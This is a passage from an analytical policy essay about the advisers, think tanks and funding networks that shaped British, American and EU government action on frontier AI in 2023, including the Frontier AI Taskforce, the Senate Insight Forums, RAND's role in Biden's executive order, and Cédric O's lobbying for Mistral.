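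Bengio's relationship with the government began after it became interested in frontier AI. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the advisory board "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio". Within two months of the board's announcement, Bengio had agreed to chair a report on the state of AI science for all 28 countries at the summit. Clifford counted persuading him as an achievement for Britain. Bengio had won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, and officials could rely on other scientists' judgement of him without knowing him themselves. His case is evidence that a government can form a relationship with an adviser in weeks if the adviser is already credible. Very few advisers have that much credibility, so his case gives an unknown researcher little reason to expect to make contacts once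 a crisis has begun.

It is harder to tell why the government chose Hogarth, because his essay, his occupation and his acquaintances would all have counted in his favour. The essay appeared nine weeks before his appointment, which roughly fits Milton Friedman's theory that governments in a crisis take up ideas that are already available. Yet the government also wanted a body like the Vaccine Taskforce, whose first chair, Kate Bingham, was a venture capitalist, and it may simply have looked for another investor who could hire people fast. Hogarth also belonged to the small circle of London technology investors, where someone close to ministers could easily have vouched for him.

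Nitarshan Rajkumar had much less standing than any of these men. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, recruited him to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and he paused his PhD to join in April. The Frontier AI Taskforce said he had three years' experience at the frontier of AI and had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on safety. That praise comes from Hogarth, who was trying to recruit more people like him. But from April to June, Rajkumar was the only person in a department of about 1,500 civil servants who had done frontier AI research.

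Ordinary civil service ties also mattered. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. He knew how to get a decision out of Downing Street, which complemented the advice university experts could give on testing models for dangerous abilities.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience

By 2023, CLTR, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, had been writing for the British government for about two years. CLTR's *Our Work* lists the report *Future Proof* in June 2021, evidence to a government review of computing in August 2022, and a set of AI policy proposals that September. It dates CLTR's evidence to the Commons inquiry on AI governance to 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

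Much of CLTR's work was on subjects other than AI. It published proposals on biosecurity and on how government should manage risk, and submitted evidence on the Integrated Review, Britain's statement of its security and foreign policy. Being routinely useful in this way also helped the banks that knew Timothy Geithner at the New York Fed. A civil servant who had read a sensible CLTR paper on pandemics would have some reason to read its next one on AI, though not necessarily to trust it as much.

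In August 2023 CLTR published a briefing paper on AI risk with a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI (CETaS and CLTR (2023)). This linked a small think tank to a much better-known name. CLTR then helped with *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a 50-page government paper on what companies could do to develop AI responsibly. CLTR's *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* describes contributing to and reviewing parts of the paper, particularly those on reporting about models, sharing information and company risk governance. Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, attended the first day of the summit and joined the department on secondment one day a week to advise on regulation.

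This is good evidence of access, and better than most organisations can offer, because CLTR's contribution to a particular document could in principle be checked. It does not show influence. Comparing drafts of the paper from before and after CLTR's comments would show what changed, but another reviewer might have asked for the same changes. CLTR announced the secondment only after the summit, so the secondment cannot explain how CLTR gained access that summer. It looks more like a result of CLTR's having been useful.

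In the spring of 2024, after attention had shifted elsewhere, CLTR was still advising several of the department's policy teams on regulation and had completed another brief for them on how AI developers should manage risk. It also briefed representatives of the Labour Party, then in opposition, which took little effort and gave CLTR some protection against a change of government.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

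The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began work in 2016 and left Oxford University in 2021 to become a separate organisation. By its own account, in 2023 it gave "extensive advice" to British policymakers, wrote a number of memos for them and seconded staff to the department. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, and a colleague published a blog post before the summit on what it should try to accomplish, and GovAI offered remarks at the event.

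The annual report describes the secondments as a way of supplying "implementation capacity". This is an unusual asset for a research institute to have built up, but the department needed it. It had one frontier AI researcher, and officials had decisions to carry out and too few people who understood the subject. A secondee who could draft a technical annex on her first morning was more useful to them than another memo.

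Garfinkel also admitted, after GovAI had spent seven years on the subject, that governments were unsure what to do and that "concrete policy proposals are in short supply". Friedman wanted plans ready for a crisis, while Dafoe wanted people ready who could make them. GovAI's experience in Britain looks more like what Dafoe predicted, because officials used its people while most of the proposals were still unwritten. A critic could reply that GovAI had enough time in those seven years to write some.

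One proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*, did arrive during the window. GovAI researchers wrote it with many others, and it set out possible safety standards and considered giving regulators the power to license the most capable models. Its list of 24 authors shows how small the field was. Whittlestone, who went to the department from CLTR, was one. Another was Divya Siddarth, who joined the taskforce on secondment and whose Collective Intelligence Project was among its first partners. A third, Jade Leung, left OpenAI for the taskforce that autumn and later became the AI Safety Institute's chief technology officer. An official who consulted GovAI, CLTR and a partner organisation might have thought she was getting three independent opinions when their staff had already agreed on a text.

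GovAI's trainees took jobs at the same institutions. Its fellowships took on 12 people in 2022 and 24 in 2023, and former fellows went to the AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the AI Now Institute, which is often critical of the large companies. Two of the three core staff whose departures GovAI announced joined Anthropic. These moves give a research institute contacts in government that take no effort to maintain, but they also put some of its alumni in negotiations on behalf of the companies and others on behalf of the state.

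GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, mostly on staff, which was little compared with the taskforce's £100 million. Its donors probably got good value if its help even slightly improved how Britain used that money, but much less value if the department would have found equally good people elsewhere.

### A team in eleven weeks

The taskforce's recruitment is the best evidence against the claim that outsiders must build their ties in advance, because a government with almost no AI expertise acquired a respectable research team in one summer. Hogarth measured expertise by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total was three when he arrived in June and over 50 by 7 September, and by 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce put it at 150. The measure is crude, since ten people with five years each would count the same as 25 people with two, but reassigning civil servants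 could not have produced such an increase.

Most of the recruits do not seem to have needed a previous connection to ministers. They came from DeepMind, Microsoft, universities, and nonprofit research groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. They all had technical experience that the government could not find internally. For a researcher preparing for a crisis, this favours building technical skill over networking in Westminster.

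It is less damaging to Dafoe's broader argument. The taskforce could hire safety researchers quickly because donors, universities and companies had spent years training them. The government relied on that earlier investment, much as the physicists of 1939 relied on Alexander Sachs's acquaintance with Roosevelt. If the world had had only five specialists in frontier AI, the taskforce could not have built a team by September, even with £100 million.

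Connections helped with recruitment by giving the government credibility with researchers, whereas the asset argument emphasises researchers' credibility with the government. Hogarth said his hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, since it couldn't match company pay. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he thanked people there who had privately urged their contacts to apply and had been "spending their goodwill with company leaders" on the taskforce's behalf (Frontier AI Taskforce). In 2023 researchers had reason to doubt that a government department could do serious AI research, and a respected colleague's word helped to reassure them.

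Hiring was also quick because people expected the work to matter. Mian told the committee that officials had worried that they might not attract good candidates and had been "pleasantly surprised". Researchers might be much slower to leave well-paid jobs for a government that had ignored the subject and showed no sign of starting to take it seriously.

The same events weaken the claim that advisers created the government's interest. Clifford told MPs that an extraordinary level of investment over the previous 18 months had made both the public and policymakers pay attention to AI. Anyone could use ChatGPT, and by June hundreds of scientists and executives had publicly compared AI with nuclear war, so a prime minister did not need a think tank to bring the subject to his attention. On this explanation, the government became interested because of these events and then looked for people who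 understood them. CLTR's submissions of 2021 and 2022 are consistent with this, because they did not by themselves produce a taskforce, a summit or an institute.

Building credibility and relationships beforehand could still have determined whom the government found when it started looking for advice. The argument that these are assets requires only that, but it is a smaller achievement than prompting the government to look.

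### Narrow networks and conflicts of interest

The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, investigated the taskforce's members in the weeks before the summit, and Byline Times published its findings on 30 October. The nonprofit complained that the members were too close to AI companies and that too many of them belonged to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that had paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk.

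Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of DeepMind. The Citizens (2023) noted that the two had also invested in 2017. Clifford was therefore preparing a summit on the risks of frontier AI while his own business depended partly on the founders of DeepMind, one of the companies under discussion. He was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First but planned to return, and did so within days of the summit. Bengio had a more remote connection through Mila, his institute in Montreal, which had received $10 million from Google in three gifts since 2016.

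The charges about effective altruism concerned money and personal ties. According to Byline Times, Christiano had been a technical adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when it gave $30 million to Christiano's employer, OpenAI, in 2017. Karnofsky was now advising Christiano's research centre, whose evaluation team was a taskforce partner. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher helping the taskforce plan its work, had studied under Bengio and had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. Byline Times called this money personal, though academic grants of that size usually pay for a research group.

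None of this shows that anyone gave dishonest advice. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the relationships behind the OpenAI grant, on a page that The Citizens cites. The article also left out the three security officials and the doctor who made up the majority of the advisory board. But the facts are relevant even if everyone behaved well, because Christiano sat on the board of a body that chose ARC Evals as a partner, and the public had no way of knowing whether he took part in that choice.

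The government's response was poor. The taskforce had promised that appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but when The Citizens asked what that meant in practice, the department did not answer. Publishing each adviser's interests and the decisions they had stood aside from would have taken little effort, and it would have given outsiders a reason to trust the advice beyond the taskforce's own assurance.

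Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would have excluded much of the available expertise. Only a handful of companies could afford to train frontier models, so most people who understood those models well had worked for one of them, invested in one or taken its research money. If the department had excluded them all, it would have been left with Rajkumar and some of the academics. It could more sensibly have let conflicted experts explain the technology but kept them out of decisions about particular companies, and perhaps it did.

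### The civil society letter

Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter to Sunak that the event had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that it favoured speculative dangers over harms already occurring. Connected by Data, the campaign group that published *Data Policy Digest* (2023), coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions.

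The unions' complaint matters to the argument for building credibility and relationships in advance, because the unions had done this too. The Trades Union Congress has dealt with British governments since the nineteenth century, though its contacts were no doubt weaker under the Conservatives than under Labour. It also wanted to discuss employment and surveillance at work, while Sunak wanted to discuss models that might help terrorists. An organisation can have decades of relationships and deep knowledge of its subject and still find that the government wants advice on a different one.

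Mian rejected much of the criticism when MPs put it to him. He said reports had "massively oversold" the division between civil society groups worried about present harms and technical organisations worried about existential ones, and he pointed to the published list of groups that had attended. Clifford added that one of the taskforce's demonstrations at the summit concerned bias. It showed a model giving less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class.

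The government had also consulted somewhat more widely. The British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences, held a private roundtable with the department on 12 October, one of four official events whose conclusions were meant to inform the planning. The networks also overlapped more than the dispute suggests. In the week before the summit, a CLTR adviser took part in a Connected by Data discussion about definitions of AI safety. CLTR afterwards urged the government to draw on "a wider base of civil society expertise".

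These replies are stronger on attendance than on influence over the agenda. By 12 October the government had published its objectives for the summit, and the taskforce had been working with its first technical partners for at least a month. Mian himself told the committee that for technical expertise his department had relied on "quite a small set of organisations", some of them very small. Groups asked for comments three weeks before the summit had some access, but those that helped design the demonstrations had a better chance of shaping what ministers talked about.

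The committee's chair, Greg Clark, worried more specifically about a voluntary standard for public bodies to report how they use algorithms. It had produced only six reports since 2022, and the white paper did not mention it. Clark contrasted this with the White House, which was drafting detailed requirements for federal agencies on matters such as policing, asylum and housing. Mian answered that existing regulators were dealing with such problems and that the department would do more on transparency. If attention to frontier AI had crowded out this work, the criticism was fair whatever the advisers' motives. But the standard dated from 2021, and officials had neglected it before the frontier specialists arrived.

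Other observers judged the summit on what it achieved. In the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill thought Sunak had reason to be pleased. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety. Both may be right, but that wouldn't answer the charge about access, since a narrow group can run a successful meeting.

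Suspicion of company influence persisted into 2025. In September of that year, ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs, dealt with Sunak's application to take a paid post at Anthropic in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive had visited him in Downing Street two years before. A job in 2025 is weak evidence about decisions in 2023, when Sunak could not have known that he would be offered it. It does show that relationships from that period lasted, and that companies as well as advisers could benefit from them.

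### What changed between March and November

The government's policy on AI legislation barely changed after the advisers arrived. The committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the King's Speech of 7 November, which set out the government's plans for new laws, did not include one. Mian told MPs the next day that the government was continuing with the approach in its white paper. The Bletchley declaration and the companies' agreement to testing were both voluntary, and Clifford acknowledged that a company could in theory withdraw from the agreement at any time.

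GovAI's researchers had helped to make a public case for regulating frontier models, and CLTR called for regulation after the summit. Safety researchers had written memos, worked in government on secondment and attended meetings, but they didn't get a law, which is evidence against the claim that they had captured the government. The outcome suited the companies better, but company influence isn't needed to explain it, because ministers had chosen to avoid new legislation in March, before Sunak met the three chief executives.

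In March the government had no team able to examine a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and by November it had one, with funding promised until the end of the decade. Several people could claim part of the credit for this change. The government announced the £100 million before it appointed Hogarth, and the companies promised access before the advisory board was formed. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* recommended that the taskforce report directly to the prime minister, and Hogarth reported to Sunak, jointly with the secretary of state. However, the institute published its advice less than a week before his appointment, so officials had probably settled the arrangement already.

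Hogarth and Rajkumar have a better claim to having shaped the taskforce than the organisations that sent in advice, because they worked inside government while it was deciding what the taskforce would do. The April announcement emphasised British competitiveness at least as much as safety. By September the taskforce described its mission as evaluating risk at the frontier of AI and was hiring people to do that. A different chair, with the same money and prime minister, might have spent the summer helping British companies build models.

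The United States also announced an AI safety institute at about the time of the summit, although its government had consulted a largely different set of people. This suggests that causes common to both countries played a part, such as the models and public alarm about them. Britain's advisers may have mattered most for timing. The British team had already been working for months when the Americans announced their institute, and it had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024 (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

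## Who advised Washington and Brussels on AI in 2023, and through what ties?

Britain gave most of its work on frontier AI in 2023 to one small taskforce, so its advisers are fairly easy to identify. In the United States, the White House, the Senate and several agencies each consulted their own experts, and reporters worked out that autumn who paid some of them. Their reporting lets us trace one investment from the launch of a research centre in 2019 to the drafting of a presidential order in October 2023. In the European Union, a former French minister used the same kind of standing with policymakers to oppose stricter rules.

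### Meetings, hearings and promises

| Date in 2023 | Occasion | Main participants | Most likely reason for inviting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | White House meeting | Chief executives of Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Their companies built the leading models |
| 16 May | Senate hearing | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, the psychologist Gary Marcus | Company position; in Marcus's case, public criticism of AI firms |
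| 20 June | President Joe Biden's meeting in San Francisco | Researchers and critics, including Fei-Fei Li, Joy Buolamwini and Tristan Harris | Scientific standing and public campaigning |
| 21 July | Voluntary commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Only they could make the promises |
| 25 July | Senate hearing | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Company position; scientific standing |
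| 13 September to 6 December | Senate AI Insight Forums | 163 people | Mixed |

The companies' positions in the industry explain much of this list. The White House wanted promises about testing and labelling that only the developers could give, so it would have had to meet them whether or not it believed their executives. Size was not the only qualification, since Anthropic, a two-year-old company with a tiny fraction of Meta's staff, sent its chief executive to the May meeting, which Meta did not attend. Anthropic had a model that competed with the best, which is enough to explain its invitation without assuming personal ties to the White House.

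In July, seven companies promised to test their systems thoroughly before release and to tell users when content was AI-generated. Eight more joined on 12 September (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*). The promises were not binding and did not require developers and the government to trust each other.

The critics at Biden's June meeting had no product that the government needed. Buolamwini had shown that facial recognition software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, and Harris had campaigned for years against the design of social media. They had built public reputations before ChatGPT appeared, though not necessarily relationships with anyone in the White House.

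The two Senate hearings belong to a series of six that Leach (2026) analysed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Over 15 hours, 21 witnesses testified, and Leach found that they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. The first two hearings were more balanced, with three of their six witnesses working for companies. Leach mainly examines how witnesses taught senators to think about AI. She argues that they used stories about its past and future to make some kinds of regulation seem impractical or even anti-American.

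If Leach is right, a witness with no earlier ties to policymakers can influence a law years later without ever discussing its provisions. An analysis of transcripts can show that senators and executives described AI in similar terms, but not that the senators learned those terms from the executives, because a senator who already thought that way would have sounded much the same.

### Counting the Senate forums

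Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were inadequate for AI, so he and Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" instead. The first drew the most criticism. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 expected guests. Axios (2023) reported Schumer's response that the group was balanced because it also included ethicists, academics, and labour and civil rights organisations.

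Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, reports a total of 165 guests across the nine forums. Mike Capps, who runs an AI company and attended the seventh forum, told her that by the end "there were a lot of folks who do real work".

Miller published the guest lists for the later forums, so readers can check his impression. The next table sorts the guests by the position listed beside their names. The business column includes investors, consultants and trade associations. A few people could go in more than one column. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, counts as a nonprofit guest here because he came to the ninth forum as chair of a nonprofit.

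| Forum | Business | Universities | Unions | Other nonprofits | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Innovation | 8 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| 3. Workforce | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| 5. Elections | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
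| 8. Catastrophic risks | 7 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| 9. National security | 11 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Forums 2 to 9 | 58 | 19 | 13 | 46 | 7 | 143 |

Business took about 41% of these places, compared with about 60% at the first forum, so Capps was right that the later guests were more varied. But fewer senators came to hear them. More than 65 attended the first forum, though they weren't allowed to ask questions. Apart from the four hosts, Miller names only two senators who came to any part of the eighth forum and five who came to the ninth. A union official who spoke in November therefore reached far fewer senators than Mark Zuckerberg did in September, despite having the same formal access. Capps also saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes, and their attendance may matter more than it seems because staff do most of the drafting.

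Only three of the 143 places went to organisations devoted mainly to catastrophic or long-term risks: the Future of Life Institute, the Legal Priorities Project and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yet Schumer began the eighth forum by asking all 17 guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI would end in disaster. The term came from the small community around such organisations, but newspapers were using it by December 2023, so he may not have learned it from an adviser.

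Russell told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited them to discuss extreme risk at all. Their answers could still have been sincere, since people who think a technology is safe are more likely to invest in it. But the senators couldn't learn much from answers they could have predicted from the speakers' employers.

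In May 2024 the four hosts published their conclusions as a roadmap from the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They urged Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and development, a figure from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Schmidt had chaired that commission and attended two of the nine forums. At the ninth, Schumer asked him the first few questions.

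Of the forum guests, Schmidt has the clearest claim to have benefited from earlier standing. But his commission's number was an idea "lying around" in Friedman's sense, so the senators could have copied it from the report without ever meeting him. They also had their own reasons to like it. Schumer and Young had been sponsoring bills to increase research spending since 2020. The roadmap left the legislation to committees, and that Congress ended without passing a comprehensive AI law.

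### From Georgetown to the White House

The investment that attracted the most scrutiny was Open Philanthropy's funding of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave the centre $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, according to Bordelon's (2023) Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. These grants were almost all of the centre's money.

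CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had previously run a research agency for the American intelligence services. The grant therefore gave an institution with dozens of researchers to somebody who already knew Washington. Many of those researchers worked on questions that security officials were asking anyway, such as how far China depended on foreign computer chips.

Matheny held senior posts in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022, then became chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that has advised the American government since the 1940s. While in the White House he hired Ben Buchanan, a senior researcher at CSET, to work on AI policy. Government records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that he did this through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970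 law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan stayed on and was the White House's special adviser on AI by the time of the 2023 order.

The records show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary after he joined the White House, but the government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his work there. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. The newspaper also notes that donors often back people who already agree with them.

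Matheny's earlier job more clearly helped him as a recruiter. He needed somebody who understood both AI and national security, and he had just spent two years working with such people. An able researcher from elsewhere might have done as well, but Matheny would have had to find out how good she was. He had learned much more about his colleagues' ability by working with them daily than he would have by meeting them at conferences. The model in which advisers earn belief through their record would predict this advantage for former colleagues.

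The ties were also recent. Matheny had left the White House 16 months before Biden signed his order on AI, and most of his former colleagues were still there. If Biden had lost office in the meantime, RAND would have been sending its ideas to people Matheny didn't know.

### Who wrote the executive order?

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Among other things, its fourth section, on safety and security, required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about the models' training and safety test results. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop guidelines for testing.

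RAND helped with this section, but how much is disputed. In an accusatory letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, says Matheny acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesman later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico, which Cruz cites, reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4.

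Cruz also compared the order with Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House alongside Matheny. According to Cruz, the order contains all six policies Alstott recommended on 19 September, nearly six weeks before Biden signed it. Cruz opposed the order and accused the administration of censorship in the same letter, so he had reason to make RAND look powerful. Even an exact match wouldn't show whether Alstott persuaded the White House or recommended to senators what he knew its staff had already decided to do.

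The claim became stronger as others repeated it. *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a March 2024 opinion article in the Daily Beast, carries a correction about whether RAND drafted the order. The article says RAND "helped consult and guide" the order, which is closer to what both sides accept.

Other parts of the order had other origins. Pirate Wires, citing the Brookings Institution, calls the order the longest ever written. It covered workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI, as well as safety. According to its text, it builds on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and on a risk management framework that the standards institute published in January 2023. Alondra Nelson led the work on the Blueprint from inside the White House. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who became one of the sharpest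 critics of RAND's network, co-authored it.

The executive order also drew on the promises companies made in July. Developers had already agreed to test their models before release, and the order required the largest of them to report the results. When the White House announced those promises, it said it was already working on an executive order, so RAND's later drafts cannot have been the reason for it.

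RAND could more plausibly have changed the details. The reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was probably more than any existing model had used. Choosing such a threshold takes technical knowledge that few officials have. RAND's staff could have supplied it, but so could Buchanan or the companies.

RAND had access to the White House and probably some influence over the wording of section 4, but its leaders did not secure their most ambitious proposal, which was licensing. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, and in April 2023 Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. The order created no licences. It could not easily have done so without a new law, and Congress didn't pass one.

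### Fellows in congressional offices

Few members of Congress employed anyone who understood AI. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and a legislator's staff budget has to cover every subject from farming to foreign policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, selected people with technical knowledge, trained them, and paid their salaries while they worked in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank for a year or more. The host office chose whom to take and supervised the work.

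Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows. Bordelon found that by October 2023, each of Schumer's three Insight Forum co-hosts had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had joined Josh Hawley in proposing licensing for advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, the House Science Committee, RAND and CSET. Photographs from the first Insight Forum, which was closed to journalists, show at least two Horizon fellows in the room.

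A fellowship gets someone close to policymakers faster than earning a senator's trust from outside. A fellow sees the senator's aides every day, hears which bills are moving, and can write a briefing before an outside institute knows one is wanted. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow permanently. If Blanes i Vidal and colleagues are right about lobbyists, former fellows should also be valuable contacts as long as the people they worked for remain in office.

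The placements are weaker evidence of influence. Young's office told Bordelon that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. Heinrich's said that its fellow always worked under senior staff. Blumenthal's would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Senators' offices would be unlikely to admit that a fellow with outside funding had written their policy, but Blumenthal could have got the idea of licensing from Altman, who had publicly asked his subcommittee for it in May.

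Other groups funded government staff before Horizon did. Winters (2022) described in *Playing Both Sides* how Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. The American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress also fund fellows in Congress.

### The dispute over funded networks

Bordelon's article started a national argument about these arrangements. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a guest at the first forum, told him that the emphasis on speculative dangers would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. She was worried about the effects existing systems were already having on bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench the largest companies, because few others could afford to comply.

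Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then lose interest, in which case any time senators spent on human extinction would leave less for discrimination. He also objected that legislators might not know who was behind the advice, describing the network as "all kind of hidden."

Two ethics specialists made narrower complaints. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues their funders have an interest in. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying foreign policy staff through an apparently independent foundation.

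They meant a financial interest. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic. One of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and another, Holden Karnofsky, was married to the company's president. Matheny had just joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

The organisations had answers to most of this:

- Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the fellowship pursued no particular policy, did not select people for their views on long-term risks and did not steer them to particular offices. He added that government ought to have enough experts of its own to make such programmes unnecessary.
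- Jeffrey Hiday, for RAND, said that strict rules kept funders from affecting its findings. Its grants from Open Philanthropy, which came to more than $15 million in April and May 2023, had not affected its recommendations either. He also denied that studying catastrophic risks prevented anyone from studying other harms.
- Mike Levine, for Open Philanthropy, said that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows and funded many people who did not share its concerns. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and leave smaller ones alone.

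Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also promised there to value ideological diversity, so the document doesn't prove that anyone screened applicants for their beliefs. But people who read it would have known what the funder cared about, and those who thought the subject foolish may not have applied. Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

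Levine and Raji may both be right about licensing. A rule that applies only to very large models doesn't burden a small company today, but it does once that company grows enough to compete with the leaders, who by then have lawyers and procedures in place.

The evidence that the network served Anthropic's profits is thin. In June 2023 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Matheny and other researchers with Open Philanthropy funding supported it. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, yet people he funded disagreed with Clark on the most important question of the year. A shared belief that advanced AI is dangerous better explains their behaviour, including why they went to work for, invested in and tried to regulate the same few companies.

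The record up to December 2023 only partly supports the remaining objection, about attention, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Catastrophic risk was the subject of one of the nine forums, but unions alone had more than four times as many places at forums two to nine as the three organisations devoted to such risks. The executive order also had whole sections on civil rights and workers. Alstott's testimony, however, made an impression that a count of seats doesn't measure. Senator Mitt Romney said that evidence from him and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", although "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened.

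The critics also had ties to policymakers. Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, attended the second forum, as did Nelson, and the order that RAND helped with also drew on their Blueprint. Raji complained that her side had much less money and was less organised, which seems correct. In late September the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held their own briefing on civil rights and AI, which a senator attended. But it is hard to imagine these groups raising the $97 million that CSET had received from one donor.

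Disclosure would easily have met Skaggs's complaint. In October 2023, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", but Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website, though it did not make obvious where the money came from. Alstott's handling of his licensing proposal was worse. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, but he asked other recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the document wasn't final, but the request still made an ordinary policy proposal look secret when Bordelon obtained the email.

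Stretton's rule would be harder to apply. Nearly every organisation that pays for a technical fellow has an opinion about technology policy, including scientific societies that want larger research budgets. If Congress barred all these fellows from working on issues in their own fields, it would have to hire its own experts or depend even more on lobbyists.

### Cédric O and Mistral

Advisers with long-standing ties to the White House mostly wanted more oversight of frontier models, but Cédric O, the best-known adviser in Europe with similar ties to government, wanted less. He was treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's first presidential campaign and France's digital minister from 2019 to 2022. In 2023 he became a founding adviser to Mistral, a new Paris company building large language models, and acquired shares in it.

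The European Union was then completing its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI according to its use, with strict rules for purposes such as hiring and policing. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which have no single use. National governments began discussing the gap in late 2021, but how to regulate these models became the most contentious issue in the law only after OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put binding duties on the models' developers.

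O campaigned against this. He helped organise an open letter warning that the Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness, which more than 150 European executives signed at the end of June. In September the French government put him on its advisory committee on generative AI, together with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. In November, France, Germany and Italy told the other governments that they opposed binding rules for the models themselves. They proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties, and the negotiations nearly collapsed.

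O may have won his old government's support for his new company, Mistral. The company was a few months old and had a few dozen employees, so it did not get a hearing because of its size. As a minister, O had also helped negotiate Europe's rules for large online platforms. When someone with that record says a regulation goes too far, he sounds more credible than an ordinary company lobbyist because, as in Morris's model, people do not expect him to say it. But O now had a financial interest in the answer, and officials who knew this had good reason to discount what he said.

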